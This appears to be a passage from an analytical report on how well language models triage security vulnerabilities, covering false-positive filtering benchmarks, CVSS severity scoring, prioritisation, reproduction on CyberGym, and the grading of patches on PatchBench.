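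Zheng and colleagues also looked for bias in the human decisions that serve as ground truth. They found 259 pairs of similar reports with different outcomes. The reporter with the higher reputation on the platform had the better outcome in 60 per cent of the pairs, and the reporter with the lower reputation did in 25 per cent. In the rest, both had the same reputation. The researchers see this as a sign that reviewers are more lenient towards people they trust.

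But HackerOne raises a reporter's reputation by seven points for each resolved report and lowers it for a rejected one, so success also produces reputation. The paired reports could also come from different programmes. In the study's main example, two people reported that an attacker could load a website invisibly inside another page and trick visitors into clicking on it. Palo Alto Software fixed the problem, while Kubernetes replied that nothing sensitive could happen on its site, and both decisions may have been right. Reviewers may favour reporters with high reputations, but this evidence doesn't establish that they do. A better test would be to have reviewers judge the reports without seeing the reporter's name.

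### Warnings from code scanners

A static-analysis scanner searches source code for risky patterns without running it, and most of what it flags is harmless. Sorting its warnings is like sorting reports, except that the model gets a code location and a suspected type of weakness instead of an argument. *SASTBENCH* (Feiglin and Dar, 2026) cites estimates that 8 to 30 per cent of warnings are real, depending on the programming language. A security company found that 99.5 per cent of warnings about one type of flaw in Python web applications were false.

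Feiglin and Dar's benchmark has 2,737 cases in 38 programming languages. The 299 real vulnerabilities come from CVEs reported after February 2025, later than the training data of any model tested. For the other 2,438 cases, they ran the free version of Semgrep on the same projects. They labelled a warning false unless it concerned the same type of weakness as a known vulnerability in the project or was in the same function as one. An agent gets the whole codebase and the suspicious lines, and answers "true positive" or "false positive".

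Only 11 per cent of the cases are real, so a program that always answered "false positive" would be right 89 per cent of the time. Feiglin and Dar therefore rank the agents by the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of correct "true" and "false" answers, FP is the number of harmless warnings called real, and FN is the number of real vulnerabilities dismissed. A perfect score is 1, and guessing scores 0.

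The best agent, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt that a security researcher had helped to write, had an MCC of 0.148. It recognised about 174 of the 299 vulnerabilities (58 per cent) but also accepted about 858 harmless warnings as real, so its precision was 17 per cent. Around 7 per cent of the warnings it dismissed were real, well above the 2 per cent threshold. With a similar prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had higher recall (72 per cent) but lower precision (14 per cent). Llama 4 Maverick had the highest accuracy, 68 per cent, but its MCC was slightly below zero.

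The security prompt mattered more than access to the rest of the code. Gemini scored 0.072 when it saw only the flagged lines and 0.084 when it could read other files and search the project. In one case, a website checked that a link led to one of its own pages but missed addresses beginning with two slashes, which browsers treat as links to another site. With a simple prompt, Sonnet 4.5 assumed from the variable name "pathname" that the variable could hold only a path, and classified the code as safe. With the security prompt, it examined the check and found the gap. *vEcho* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also describes the gains from filtering warnings with language models as limited, and attributes this to filters that judge each warning without the context of the whole project.

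The best F1 in SASTBENCH was 0.262, much lower than the 0.955 reached by an agent filtering scanner warnings in *Sifting the Noise*. Differences in the labels and the mix of cases probably contribute a good deal to this gap, since the use of 2025 models in SASTBENCH is unlikely to explain it alone.

Nobody checked the 2,438 "false" labels one by one. If a warning labelled false points to a real but unreported flaw, an agent that recognises the flaw is marked wrong. Feiglin and Dar think this is rare, partly because stronger models had better precision as well as better recall. They also inspected a handful of cases that every model got wrong and found the labels correct.

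Another experiment shows how misleading an incomplete answer key can be. Anthropic tested its models on old versions of four software projects with 21 known bugs, and they found 316 other distinct bugs, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). A language model checked the findings, so a few of the 316 may be wrong, but the developers had already fixed or knew about 189. A grader who counted every unlisted finding as a false positive would have made the models look far less precise than they were.

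The two classes in SASTBENCH also come from different sources, since people reported the real vulnerabilities and a scanner produced the harmless cases. Scanners often miss the flaws that end up as CVEs, so a team working through scanner warnings might never see most of the 299. An agent could also learn to recognise the source of a case without judging the flaw. To check for this, Feiglin and Dar trained simple classifiers on a numerical summary of each entry, and concluded from the classifiers' limited success that shortcuts were hard to find. Yet the best classifier had an MCC of 0.26 on the held-out cases, which was higher than any agent's score on the full set. It had the advantage of training on labelled examples, and some of what it learned may be real signs of danger. Even so, a high score on this benchmark would not by itself prove that an agent can tell real flaws from harmless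 code.

### Three models on the same code

Models increasingly write vulnerability reports as well as judge them, and different models report different issues. On 18 November 2026, the software security company Echo published a comparison of Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3. Each model searched three widely used open-source packages once, with the same harness. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* reports that the nine runs produced 446 findings, which were reduced to 121 distinct issues. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

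Echo cut the 446 reports to 121 by removing repeats as well as false positives, unreachable code and documented behaviour (Mitchell, 2026, *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*), so the drop is not a false-positive rate. The 55 findings that the models rated high or critical give a better estimate of precision. Echo tried to exploit each of them with an automated proof of concept, and 42 (76 per cent) worked. Of these, 25 came from Mythos, nine from GLM-5.3 and eight from GPT-5.6 Sol, though some may be the same bug reported by two models. Only 31 of the 55 were as serious as the model had claimed. Nobody tested the findings rated medium or low, which included a flaw that was already public.

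*Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) reports that Echo used GLM-5.3, one of the three models tested, to write the proofs of concept for all three models' findings. Echo also considered GLM-5.3 the least reliable of the three at judging what an attacker could exploit. A real flaw would have counted as false if GLM-5.3 failed to write a working exploit for it, so some of the 13 failures may be GLM-5.3's mistakes rather than false reports. The packages' maintainers had not confirmed the results when Echo published them.

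Echo researcher Yuval Saggie concludes that asking which model is best is "the wrong question", because a defender who relies on one model may miss a flaw that an attacker finds with another. Security vendors benefit commercially when customers believe that one tool isn't enough, but the consultancy SRLabs saw the same pattern when it ran four models on two codebases for *beyond fable*. The combined list of findings was much longer than any single model's. SRLabs attributes this to the models' different strengths, such as reasoning about a program's architecture or tracing data through it.

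Overlap can be low even when models have the same strengths, though. Suppose three models each have a 15 per cent chance of finding any given flaw, independently. The chance that exactly one finds it is 3 × 0.15 × 0.85² = 32.5 per cent. For exactly two it is 3 × 0.15² × 0.85 = 5.7 per cent, and for all three 0.15³ = 0.3 per cent. If the models found 121 flaws between them, we would expect about 102 to be found by one model alone, 18 by two and one by all three, which is close to Echo's counts of 100, 20 and 1.

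A recall of 15 per cent is plausible. *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* reports Semgrep's own tests on one class of flaw, in which GPT-5.6 Sol found 24.7 per cent of the flaws with 75 per cent precision, and Mythos found 13.9 per cent with 80 per cent precision. The match with Echo's counts doesn't prove that chance is the only explanation, because some flaws are easier to find than others and Mythos had far more confirmed findings than its rivals. False findings also complicate the comparison, since two models are less likely to make the same mistake than to find the same real bug.

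Running each model several times would help to separate chance from real differences. If three runs of Mythos overlapped as little as one run of each model did, adding a second model might help no more than running Mythos again. Another vendor, A Security, did repeat its runs, on web applications with 14 planted vulnerabilities each. GLM-5.3 found 86 per cent of them per run but found every one at least once across three runs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, so the flaws it missed varied from run to run.

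The models in Echo's comparison also spent different amounts of time searching and didn't all read the same code. GPT-5.6 Sol finished in about 24 minutes, while GLM-5.3 took 174 and Mythos 198. One of the flaws that only Mythos reported was in code that GLM-5.3 never opened and that GPT-5.6 Sol read while looking for another kind of attack. Giving each model the same budget and a list of files to cover would show how much of the difference remains. The count of 121 also depends on someone deciding which findings describe the same bug, and every missed duplicate makes the overlap look smaller.

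Models agree much more when they judge the same item than when each chooses where to look. In SASTBENCH, where every agent got the same warnings, the models tended to be right or wrong about the same ones. A second model may therefore help a team find more flaws without helping it much to reject false reports. In *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), security companies working with Mythos and similar models told Axios that the models worked best with experienced researchers who could separate exploitable flaws from noise. XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing, rated Mythos as extremely powerful at auditing source code but weaker at confirming that an exploit works.

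## Rating severity and deciding what to fix first

Once a team accepts a report as real, it has to decide how serious the flaw is and how soon to fix it. Tests of severity rating mostly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) maintains. They use it because it turns a judgement into a number that a grader can check, and because many old reports already have a score.

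### How a CVSS score is calculated

In version 3.1, an assessor rates a flaw on eight metrics. Four describe how hard the attack is, and three describe the damage to confidentiality (reading data), integrity (changing data) and availability (keeping the system running). The eighth, scope, records whether the attacker can affect anything outside the authority that governs the vulnerable component. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* gives each rating a fixed weight:

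| Metric | Ratings and weights |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | none 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | none 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | high 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

If the scope is unchanged, the formula is:

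exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

base score = exploitability + impact

The score is 0 if there is no impact, can't exceed 10, and is rounded up to one decimal place. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical.

Suppose a logged-in customer of an online shop can open other people's orders by changing a number in the web address. The attack works over the network, has low complexity, needs only an ordinary account and doesn't depend on anyone else's actions. If the customer can see and edit only the delivery notes, confidentiality and integrity impact are both low, and there is no effect on availability:

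exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.835

impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.78 × 0.78) = 2.514

The sum is 5.349, which rounds up to a score of 5.4, or Medium. If the customer can read and change everyone's full records, both impacts are high. The impact term becomes 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44) = 5.177, and the score is 8.1, or High. Raising only one of the two impacts to high gives 7.1, which is also High, so a model can report the wrong level by getting just one of the eight ratings wrong.

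If the scope changes, the calculation uses a steeper impact formula, higher weights for attacks that need privileges, and a multiplier of 1.08. The two versions of the shop's flaw would then score 6.4 and 9.6. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to also publish the ratings, as a short string called a vector. A grader can use the vector to see which rating a model got wrong.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, released in 2023, replaces scope with two sets of impact ratings, one for the vulnerable system and one for any other systems the attack reaches. User interaction can now be passive or active, and a new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions that the attacker can't control. Version 4.0 also takes its scores from a table based on expert comparisons instead of a formula like the one above. Test-makers can't simply convert old 3.1 labels, because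 someone has to supply ratings that the original assessors never gave.

### Older models on 240 bug-bounty reports

*Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, October 2026) reports the most detailed test of severity rating on full reports. Earlier tests used the short descriptions in CVE records. In one that the paper cites, which covered more than 31,000 CVEs, GPT-5 got about 79 per cent of individual ratings right. If the errors were independent, all eight ratings in a vector would be right in only about 15 per cent of cases (0.79⁸), although a wrong vector can still produce the right severity level.

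Triagers read long reports in which researchers argue that their findings are important, and rewards usually grow with severity. So Feng and colleagues took 240 reports from Huntr, a bug-bounty platform for AI and machine-learning software, where the vendor and the researcher had agreed on a full vector. Of these, 43 were Critical, 77 High, 94 Medium and 25 Low, and one had no severity. They asked eight models to score the reports, using four kinds of prompt: a plain request, one with reasoning steps, one with a worked example, and one with both.

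Without further training, GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model did best, each getting 49.58 per cent of severity levels right. Always answering "Medium" would have scored 39.17 per cent, and a simple statistical model based on word counts scored 42.92 per cent. The two language models' lead over the word-count model is barely larger than the 6-point margin of error. Further training on past reports raised one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to 56.25 per cent, but that figure is probably too high because the researchers chose the training settings by their results on the same 240 reports.

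Most errors were ratings that were too high. Every combination of model and prompt overestimated the severity of at least 45 per cent of the reports, and the worst overestimated 91 per cent. Between 5 and 42 per cent of the answers were wrong by two levels or more, such as a Low flaw rated High. When the prompt included an example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 Low reports. Feng and colleagues point out that an assessor needs only one plausible attack to give a high score but must rule out anything worse to give a low one, and reports rarely contain the evidence for that.

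To find the causes, they compared the models' reasons with the agreed ratings on four reports, and identified three kinds of misreading:

- Models treated possible damage as proven. One flaw let an attacker overwrite files, and the report mentioned that this could be used to plant a login key. The agreed rating for confidentiality was "none", but every model that gave a usable answer chose "high", because planting a key could lead to control of the machine and then to its data.
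- Models confused serious damage with a change of scope. FIRST's specification includes an example in which a flaw in Microsoft Word lets an attacker compromise the system files of the computer. Word and those files are under the same authority, so the scope is unchanged, but all eight models said it had changed.
- Models assumed the worst when a fact was missing. If a report didn't say whether an attacker could reach a library function over the network, they tended to assume that one could.

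In the invented archive report from the start of this account, a crash when the victim opens a file scores 5.5, or Medium. If a model treats "could lead to code execution" as proven, the score rises to 7.8. If it also assumes that a server somewhere unpacks uploaded archives automatically, the score rises to 9.8, which matches the "critical" rating the reporter first proposed.

The evidence for these three causes is weaker than the evidence that scores are too high, because it comes from a close reading of four reports. Nobody has counted how often each misreading occurs in the other 236. Some errors were in arithmetic, such as when DeepSeek-R1 and the large Llama model both answered 9.8 for a vector that scores 10.0. A developer can remove such errors by asking the model only for the vector and calculating the score with a program.

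The eight models are also old. The newest, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025, and GPT-3.5-turbo dates from 2023. All of them are well behind the models of late 2026, so we can learn little about current models from comparing them. This weakens Feng and colleagues' argument that better models may not help much, which they base on DeepSeek-R1 doing no better than GPT-4o and small models coming within six points of the best.

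Two recent models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, were also tested on four reports. Opus had a Python interpreter and the CVSS specification, and got every calculation right. One report described a website that let users change their e-mail address without entering a password. Opus reasoned that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the reporter had not claimed, and gave the flaw a CVSS score of 6.1. A current frontier model also answered the Word question correctly, though it may have memorized the example.

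The researchers then had a model rewrite each report under fixed headings that separated what the attacker gains, what the proof of concept showed, what the reporter only claimed, and what was unknown. The rewritten reports contained no exploit code, which may suit vendors reluctant to send full reports to outside models. Using the rewritten report, Opus now scored the e-mail flaw 4.2.

It isn't clear that 4.2 is the better score. The NVD had rated the flaw 3.5, but the agreed Huntr score was 8.1. Huntr scores were the standard for the other 240 reports, and by that standard Opus's first score was already too low and the rewriting lowered it further. For a code-injection flaw, Opus's score fell from 9.8 to 7.8, while the two published scores were 9.4 and 9.8. The new format lowered the scores of these reports, but four cases are too few to show that it made them more accurate.

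### What Anthropic's reviewers confirmed

Anthropic has published much larger numbers for recent models, though in a different setting. Its models rate flaws they have found themselves, after examining and running the code, and outside security firms review the findings. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reported that reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89 per cent of 198 reports, and were within one level on 98 per cent. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* called this impressive but incomplete, since Anthropic had not said how often the model flagged sound code.

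A larger sample in May looked less favourable. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, and confirmed that 1,094 of them (62.4 per cent) were high or critical. Of the other 658, 165 were not valid and 493 were real but less serious.

The 89 per cent figure is the share of reviewed reports on which two ratings matched. The 62.4 per cent figure covers only findings that the model rated high or critical, and invalid findings count as failures. It is more lenient in one way, because a critical finding that reviewers reduced to high still counts as confirmed. These differences don't explain the whole gap, since even among the valid findings in the May sample, only 69 per cent stayed high or critical. The 198 reports from April were probably an easier or more carefully filtered group.

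Anthropic (2026) has since published a full comparison for 1,868 findings, on a dashboard dated 2 November:

| Model's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

The model's ratings matched the firms' in 88.0 per cent of cases. Always answering "high" would have matched in 65 per cent, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.78. The model rated 169 cases too high and 56 too low. Its "critical" ratings were the least reliable, and the firms agreed with only 170 of those 302.

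In this table, 96 per cent of the findings that the model rated high or critical kept one of those levels, compared with 69 per cent of the valid ones in May. The model may have improved, but selection is a more likely explanation for much of the change. The table covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report to maintainers, and Anthropic reports the serious ones first, so a finding that a firm lowered from high to low may never have reached the table. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings, more than three times as many as the table contains. Agreement would also have been higher if reviewers saw the model's rating before choosing their own.

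The people who maintain the software disagree with the model more often. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the findings that both had rated. The model rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. He doesn't give the number of findings, and his employer, VulnCheck, sells data for prioritising vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the difference to maintainers' own rules, which the model doesn't have when it rates a flaw but which the firms take into account. Under its policy on *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating when the two disagree.

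Outsiders can't check this explanation because the public list gives only a severity level for each finding. In an earlier article, *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity criticised the absence of CVSS vectors. Vectors would let readers tell whether the model had exaggerated the damage or underestimated the difficulty of the attack. The levels may not come from CVSS, since Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines severity only as the assessor's rating of impact.

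### From severity to priority

FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that the base score measures severity, not risk. Priority also depends on whether attackers can reach the flaw, whether anyone is exploiting it, and how important the affected system is.

CVSS has optional ratings for some of this. Suppose a hospital has the 8.1 flaw in its canteen's ordering system, which holds nothing sensitive and is reachable only from the local network, and the 5.4 flaw in the website where patients read their test results. In version 3.1, the hospital can change the first flaw's attack vector to "adjacent network" and mark confidentiality and integrity as unimportant for the canteen system, which halves their weights. Together, these changes lower the score to 5.2. For the patient website, the hospital can mark both as very important, which multiplies their weights by 1.5 and raises the score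 to 6.4. The hospital should fix the second flaw first, even though its base score is much lower.

Exploitation affects the score less in CVSS version 3.1. If no exploit exists, the score falls by at most 9 per cent, and an active attack can't raise it above the base score. Version 4.0 keeps exploit maturity as its only threat metric. *CVSS V4.0*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, says FIRST removed two other metrics from this group because many scores were too high. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* recommends adding threat and local information to the base score before using it to set priorities.

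To test a model on priority, an evaluator therefore has to supply facts about an organisation as well as a report. Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, in *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization*, did this in a simplified form. They presented the study in February 2026 at a workshop of the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). The models had to answer the four questions in the SSVC decision tree:

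- Is anyone exploiting the flaw?
- Can an attacker automate the exploit?
- How much control does an attack give?
- How badly would it harm the organisation's mission or people's wellbeing?

The test gave 384 vulnerabilities to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all small, cheap models from 2024. Half of the vulnerabilities were published before August 2023, within the period covered by all three models' training data, and half after November 2023, when all three models' training data had ended. Each model assessed every vulnerability three times with each combination of 12 prompt types and three invented organisational profiles, for a total of 124,416 queries costing about $275. The right answers to the first three questions came from CISA's published assessments, and the right answer to the fourth depended on the profile in the prompt.

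The models did slightly worse on the older half of the vulnerabilities than on the newer half, with average F1 scores of 0.393 and 0.437. If they had memorised published assessments, they should have done better on the older ones. The best combination, Gemini with step-by-step reasoning on the question about exploitation, scored 0.77 on the older half and 0.82 on the newer half.

Al Haddad and colleagues suggest that training data contain outdated and conflicting accounts of older vulnerabilities. For example, someone may write that no exploit exists a month before another person publishes one. But they didn't test this explanation, and the difference is uncertain (p = 0.075). Their statistical test treats the 144 combinations of model, prompt and question as separate observations, although all use the same vulnerabilities. The newer half may also just contain easier cases. At most, the result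 is a reason not to assume that cases from before the training cutoff always inflate a model's score.

The models scored lowest on the fourth question. None exceeded about 0.47, even though the prompt described the organisation, such as a power plant where the right answer was "high". The question about exploitation may have been easier partly because the researchers gave the models entries from the KEV catalogue and a public collection of exploits, where these existed. This is realistic, since an analyst would check the same sources, but for those flaws it tests reading more than judgement. The study didn't grade the action at the end of the tree. A wrong answer doesn't always change that action, so we can't tell from these scores how often a team would have fixed the wrong flaw first.

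### Disputed labels and partial credit

Al Haddad and colleagues report a doubtful answer in their ground truth. CISA had recorded no exploitation or proof of concept for a 2019 vulnerability, although a public database contained exploit code, so a model that knew about the code would have lost a point.

Disagreement between experts limits how accurate any model can be. Suppose qualified assessors all agree on the severity level of 60 out of 100 reports and split evenly between two levels on the other 40. If the test takes each report's label from one assessor chosen at random, a model that always picks a defensible level will match about half of the disputed labels, so its expected score is 60 + 20 = 80 per cent. A model that scores 50 per cent on this test is closer to guessing than to a perfect score, but it is only 30 points below the highest score a model could expect.

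Feng and colleagues can't work out this limit for their benchmark, because each report has only one agreed label. Of the four reports they examined with recent Claude models, Huntr and the NVD gave different scores to three and different severity levels to two. If the two sources disagreed on the level of half of all reports, and either was equally likely to provide the label, the limit would be 75 per cent, but four reports are far too few to establish that rate. A model can also exceed the limit by learning one source's habits, which may partly explain why Qwen2.5-7B improved after training on other Huntr reports. Random disagreement doesn't explain why most of the models' errors were overestimates, though.

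Feng and colleagues suggest collecting several independent vectors for each report and accepting any defensible one. An evaluator can also replace exact matching with a score that takes the size or the consequences of an error into account. Suppose five flaws have the levels Critical, High, Medium, Medium and Low, and two models rate them. Model A keeps them in the right order but rates all except the first one level too high. Model B gets the middle three right and swaps the Critical flaw with the Low one. If each level of overrating wastes one hour and each level of underrating costs ten, the results are:

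| | Exact match | Cost of errors | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 4 hours | 1.0 |
| Model B | 60% | 33 hours | −0.4 |

Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of flaws in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs, so 1 means a perfect order and −1 a reversed one. Here it uses the underlying scores, which also rank the two Medium flaws. Exact matching gives a higher score to the model that would leave the critical flaw until last.

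Weighting errors by the hours lost can also change how we read Anthropic's table. The model's ratings were too high by a total of 217 levels and too low by a total of 64. With the same hours per level as before, these errors would lose 857 hours, about three-quarters of them from underrating, the rarer mistake. Calling all 1,868 findings critical would lose 2,191 hours. But if a level of underrating lost more than about 31 times as many hours as a level of overrating, calling everything critical would lose fewer hours than using the model's ratings, so a score weighted this way can favor a policy that nobody could follow.

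Ranking avoids this problem because a model can't put every flaw first. If a team can fix 20 flaws this week, the evaluator can count how many of the 20 most urgent ones are among the model's top 20. Ranking would also help to interpret the errors in *Narratives Mislead*. Feng and colleagues warn that inflated scores reorder the queue, which happens only when some scores are inflated more than others. A ranking is less useful when a severity level triggers a fixed duty, such as a contractual promise to fix every critical flaw within a week. Under such a contract, Model A would have triggered two emergency fixes instead of one, even though it ranked the flaws perfectly.

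## Checking answers by running code

A grader can check some of a model's triage answers by running the software, for example to see whether an input triggers a flaw or a patch removes one. This is more reliable than comparing the model's severity rating with an analyst's, because that comparison depends on the analyst's judgement.

### What running the code settles

Suppose the maintainers of the invented archive library want to test whether a model can reproduce the file-name flaw. They build the last version before the fix and the first version after it, both with a sanitizer that stops the program when it misuses memory. Then they run the model's proof of concept on each version:

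| Before the fix | After the fix | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | No crash | The input triggers the flaw that the patch fixed |
| Crash | Crash | The input triggers another flaw, or the patch is incomplete |
| No crash | Crash | The input triggers a flaw that appears only in the newer version |
| No crash | No crash | The input triggers nothing the sanitizer can detect |

Only the result in the top row counts as reproducing the reported flaw. If the maintainers ran only the old version, they would also accept inputs that trigger a different flaw.

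Graders apply the patch to the vulnerable version of the library, rebuild it and check that a proof of concept known to crash the unpatched version no longer does so. They also run the project's own tests, because a patch that removed support for archives altogether would also stop the crash.

Running the code can show whether a flaw exists and whether someone can trigger it. It can also help identify duplicate reports. If the new proof of concept still crashes a build that includes the spring fix, the maintainers know they need another patch.

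A triager can't tell from a crash whether an attacker could get such an input to the program in practice, how much damage would follow, or how soon to act. The absence of a crash is even less informative, because the model may have built the wrong version or given up too early. The two-version check can grade tests made from past cases, but a triager can't run it on a new report because the fixed version doesn't exist yet.

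The method also works better for some flaws than others. A sanitizer detects memory errors, but it reports nothing when one customer opens another's invoice, because the program is running normally.

### CyberGym

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applied the two-version check to 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. The vulnerabilities all come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously runs open-source programs on automatically generated inputs, a technique called fuzzing. OSS-Fuzz retests the inputs that cause crashes every day, so when a crash stopped, the researchers could search the last day's changes for the fix. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to turn the developer's note on each fix into a short description, then inspected the results. They dropped cases where the note was too vague or covered several fixes.

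The test has four levels, which differ in what the model receives:

- At level 0, it gets only the vulnerable code and may look for any flaw.
- At level 1, the main task, it also gets the description.
- At level 2, it also gets the list of function calls that led to the crash.
- At level 3, it also gets the patch and the fixed code.

Level 1 is closest to a triager's position because the model gets a report but no fix. The typical description has 24 words, and the typical project has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines of code. The model can run an input on the vulnerable version, read the output and try again until its budget runs out.

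In the early version of the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score, 11.9 per cent, using an open-source harness called OpenHands. GPT-4.1 scored 9.4 per cent. OpenAI's o4-mini did worse than its coding ability suggested, partly because it often stopped to ask a user for confirmation. By August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 84.5 per cent and Claude Mythos 5 had reached 83.8 per cent.

Even so, CyberGym tests only one step of triage. Like SEC-bench, it contains only real flaws, and its descriptions are more reliable than most reports because they come from developers' notes on the fixes. A failure on CyberGym is therefore the model's fault, whereas a failure in a live queue could also mean that the report is false.

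If the fictional company closed every report that a model couldn't reproduce, a success rate of 84.5 per cent would leave about 39 real flaws among 789 closed reports. That share, 5 per cent, is well above the 2 per cent at which dismissal was worth the risk in the earlier example. A success rate of 97 per cent would lower it to 1 per cent. Both figures hold only if the company's reports are as easy to reproduce as CyberGym's cases, but many of the reports would concern flaws that no sanitizer detects.

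### How much of the score belongs to the model

TrendAI's *Ranked First on CyberGym* reports a score of 97 per cent for AESIR, the security vendor's own system, and puts it at the top of the leaderboard in August 2026. Systems from Sangfor, Fudan University, Microsoft and Wiz follow with about 91 to 93 per cent, all ahead of the entries for GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5.

AESIR starts with fuzzing, using stored inputs that triggered related flaws, and this solved about 30 per cent of its cases without calling a language model. When fuzzing fails, agents built on language models take over. The system uses seven models from four companies, chiefly Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than the models it beat. TrendAI concludes that a better system adds 50 percentage points, compared with a few for a better model.

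The article gives no experiment that would support the figure of 50. Supporting it would take a score for Opus 4.6 in an ordinary harness, or for AESIR with a different main model. The CyberGym paper found that different harnesses solve different cases, and TrendAI also cites this as evidence that different models solve different cases. But all four harnesses the paper compared ran the same model, GPT-4.1.

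The success of fuzzing is less surprising given that fuzzing found every flaw in CyberGym in the first place. AESIR also stores what worked on one flaw and reuses it on others in the same project, and TrendAI developed the system over 60 rounds. Some of the stored inputs may have come from cases that a language model solved earlier, so models may have contributed even to results that needed "no model call". A security team could reasonably keep such records too, but the 97 per cent doesn't measure how well the system would do on its first attempt at an unfamiliar project.

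A better way to separate model from harness is to hold one fixed and change the other. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, did this for some combinations in a test of repairing 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. These are the shares of flaws repaired:

| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The model company's own (Codex or Claude Code) | 59.2% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands | 58.2% | 47.9% |
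| Buttercup | 42.7% | not tested |
| RoboDuck | 29.6% | not tested |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score varied by up to 30 points depending on the harness. The choice of model mattered about as much, with a 27-point range among six models run in the OpenHands harness, from 31.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 58.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A score for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator names the harness.

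The results also suggest that purpose-built systems do not necessarily outperform general ones. Buttercup and RoboDuck finished in the top three of a US government competition for automated security repair, yet both did worse than general coding agents using the same model. RoboDuck stops as soon as a patch fails to apply, and Buttercup produced no patch in 23.5 per cent of tasks because its search component found no relevant code. Atlantis, the other top-three system, solved 48.4 per cent with four times the budget. Shen and colleagues attribute part of its shortfall to fixed workflows that compensated for weak planning in older models but hinder stronger ones.

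### Patches that stop only the crash

The usual check, which tests a patch only against the one known proof of concept, would have inflated the success rate on PatchBench by a factor of 1.83 across all 11 combinations. The three best combinations each stopped the original crash in more than 97 per cent of cases, but only 57 to 59 per cent of their patches passed the full set of checks.

An agent's patch for mruby, a small Ruby interpreter, stopped a known crash without fixing its cause. The compiler sometimes packed a call's arguments incorrectly, and the program crashed later, while executing the compiled code. The agent added a check where the crash occurred, but the compiler still produced faulty instructions, and a similar call could still make the program read memory it shouldn't. The developers' own fix corrected the compiler.

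To catch such patches, Shen and colleagues generated many more inputs by fuzzing. Some trigger the same flaw in other ways, and others are harmless. A patch has to stop all the crashes, produce the same output on the harmless inputs as a reference patch the researchers had checked by hand, and pass the project's own tests. With Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol, 81 patches stopped the original crash but failed these checks, and 41 of them only added an incomplete guard near the crash.

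The simple check also puts agents in the wrong order. OpenHands with GPT-5 came fourth by crashes stopped and eighth by flaws repaired.

The factor of 1.83 probably overstates the problem for ordinary flaws, because the researchers chose only cases where the correct fix is outside the functions involved in the crash. They also moved old flaws into newer code and altered the surrounding lines, because about a quarter of agents' patches on SEC-bench closely resembled the developers' own. A manual review found that about 7 per cent of the Codex and Atlantis patches that passed the fuller check left part of the underlying flaw in place.

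A second study found a similar gap without selecting for hard cases in this way. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, brought it to a wider audience in October. It is the work by Le and colleagues on 112 historical bugs from 84 projects. For each bug, they took the tests that the developers had added along with the real fix, and ran them on the models' patches:

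| Model | Crash stopped | Older tests passed | Developers' new tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

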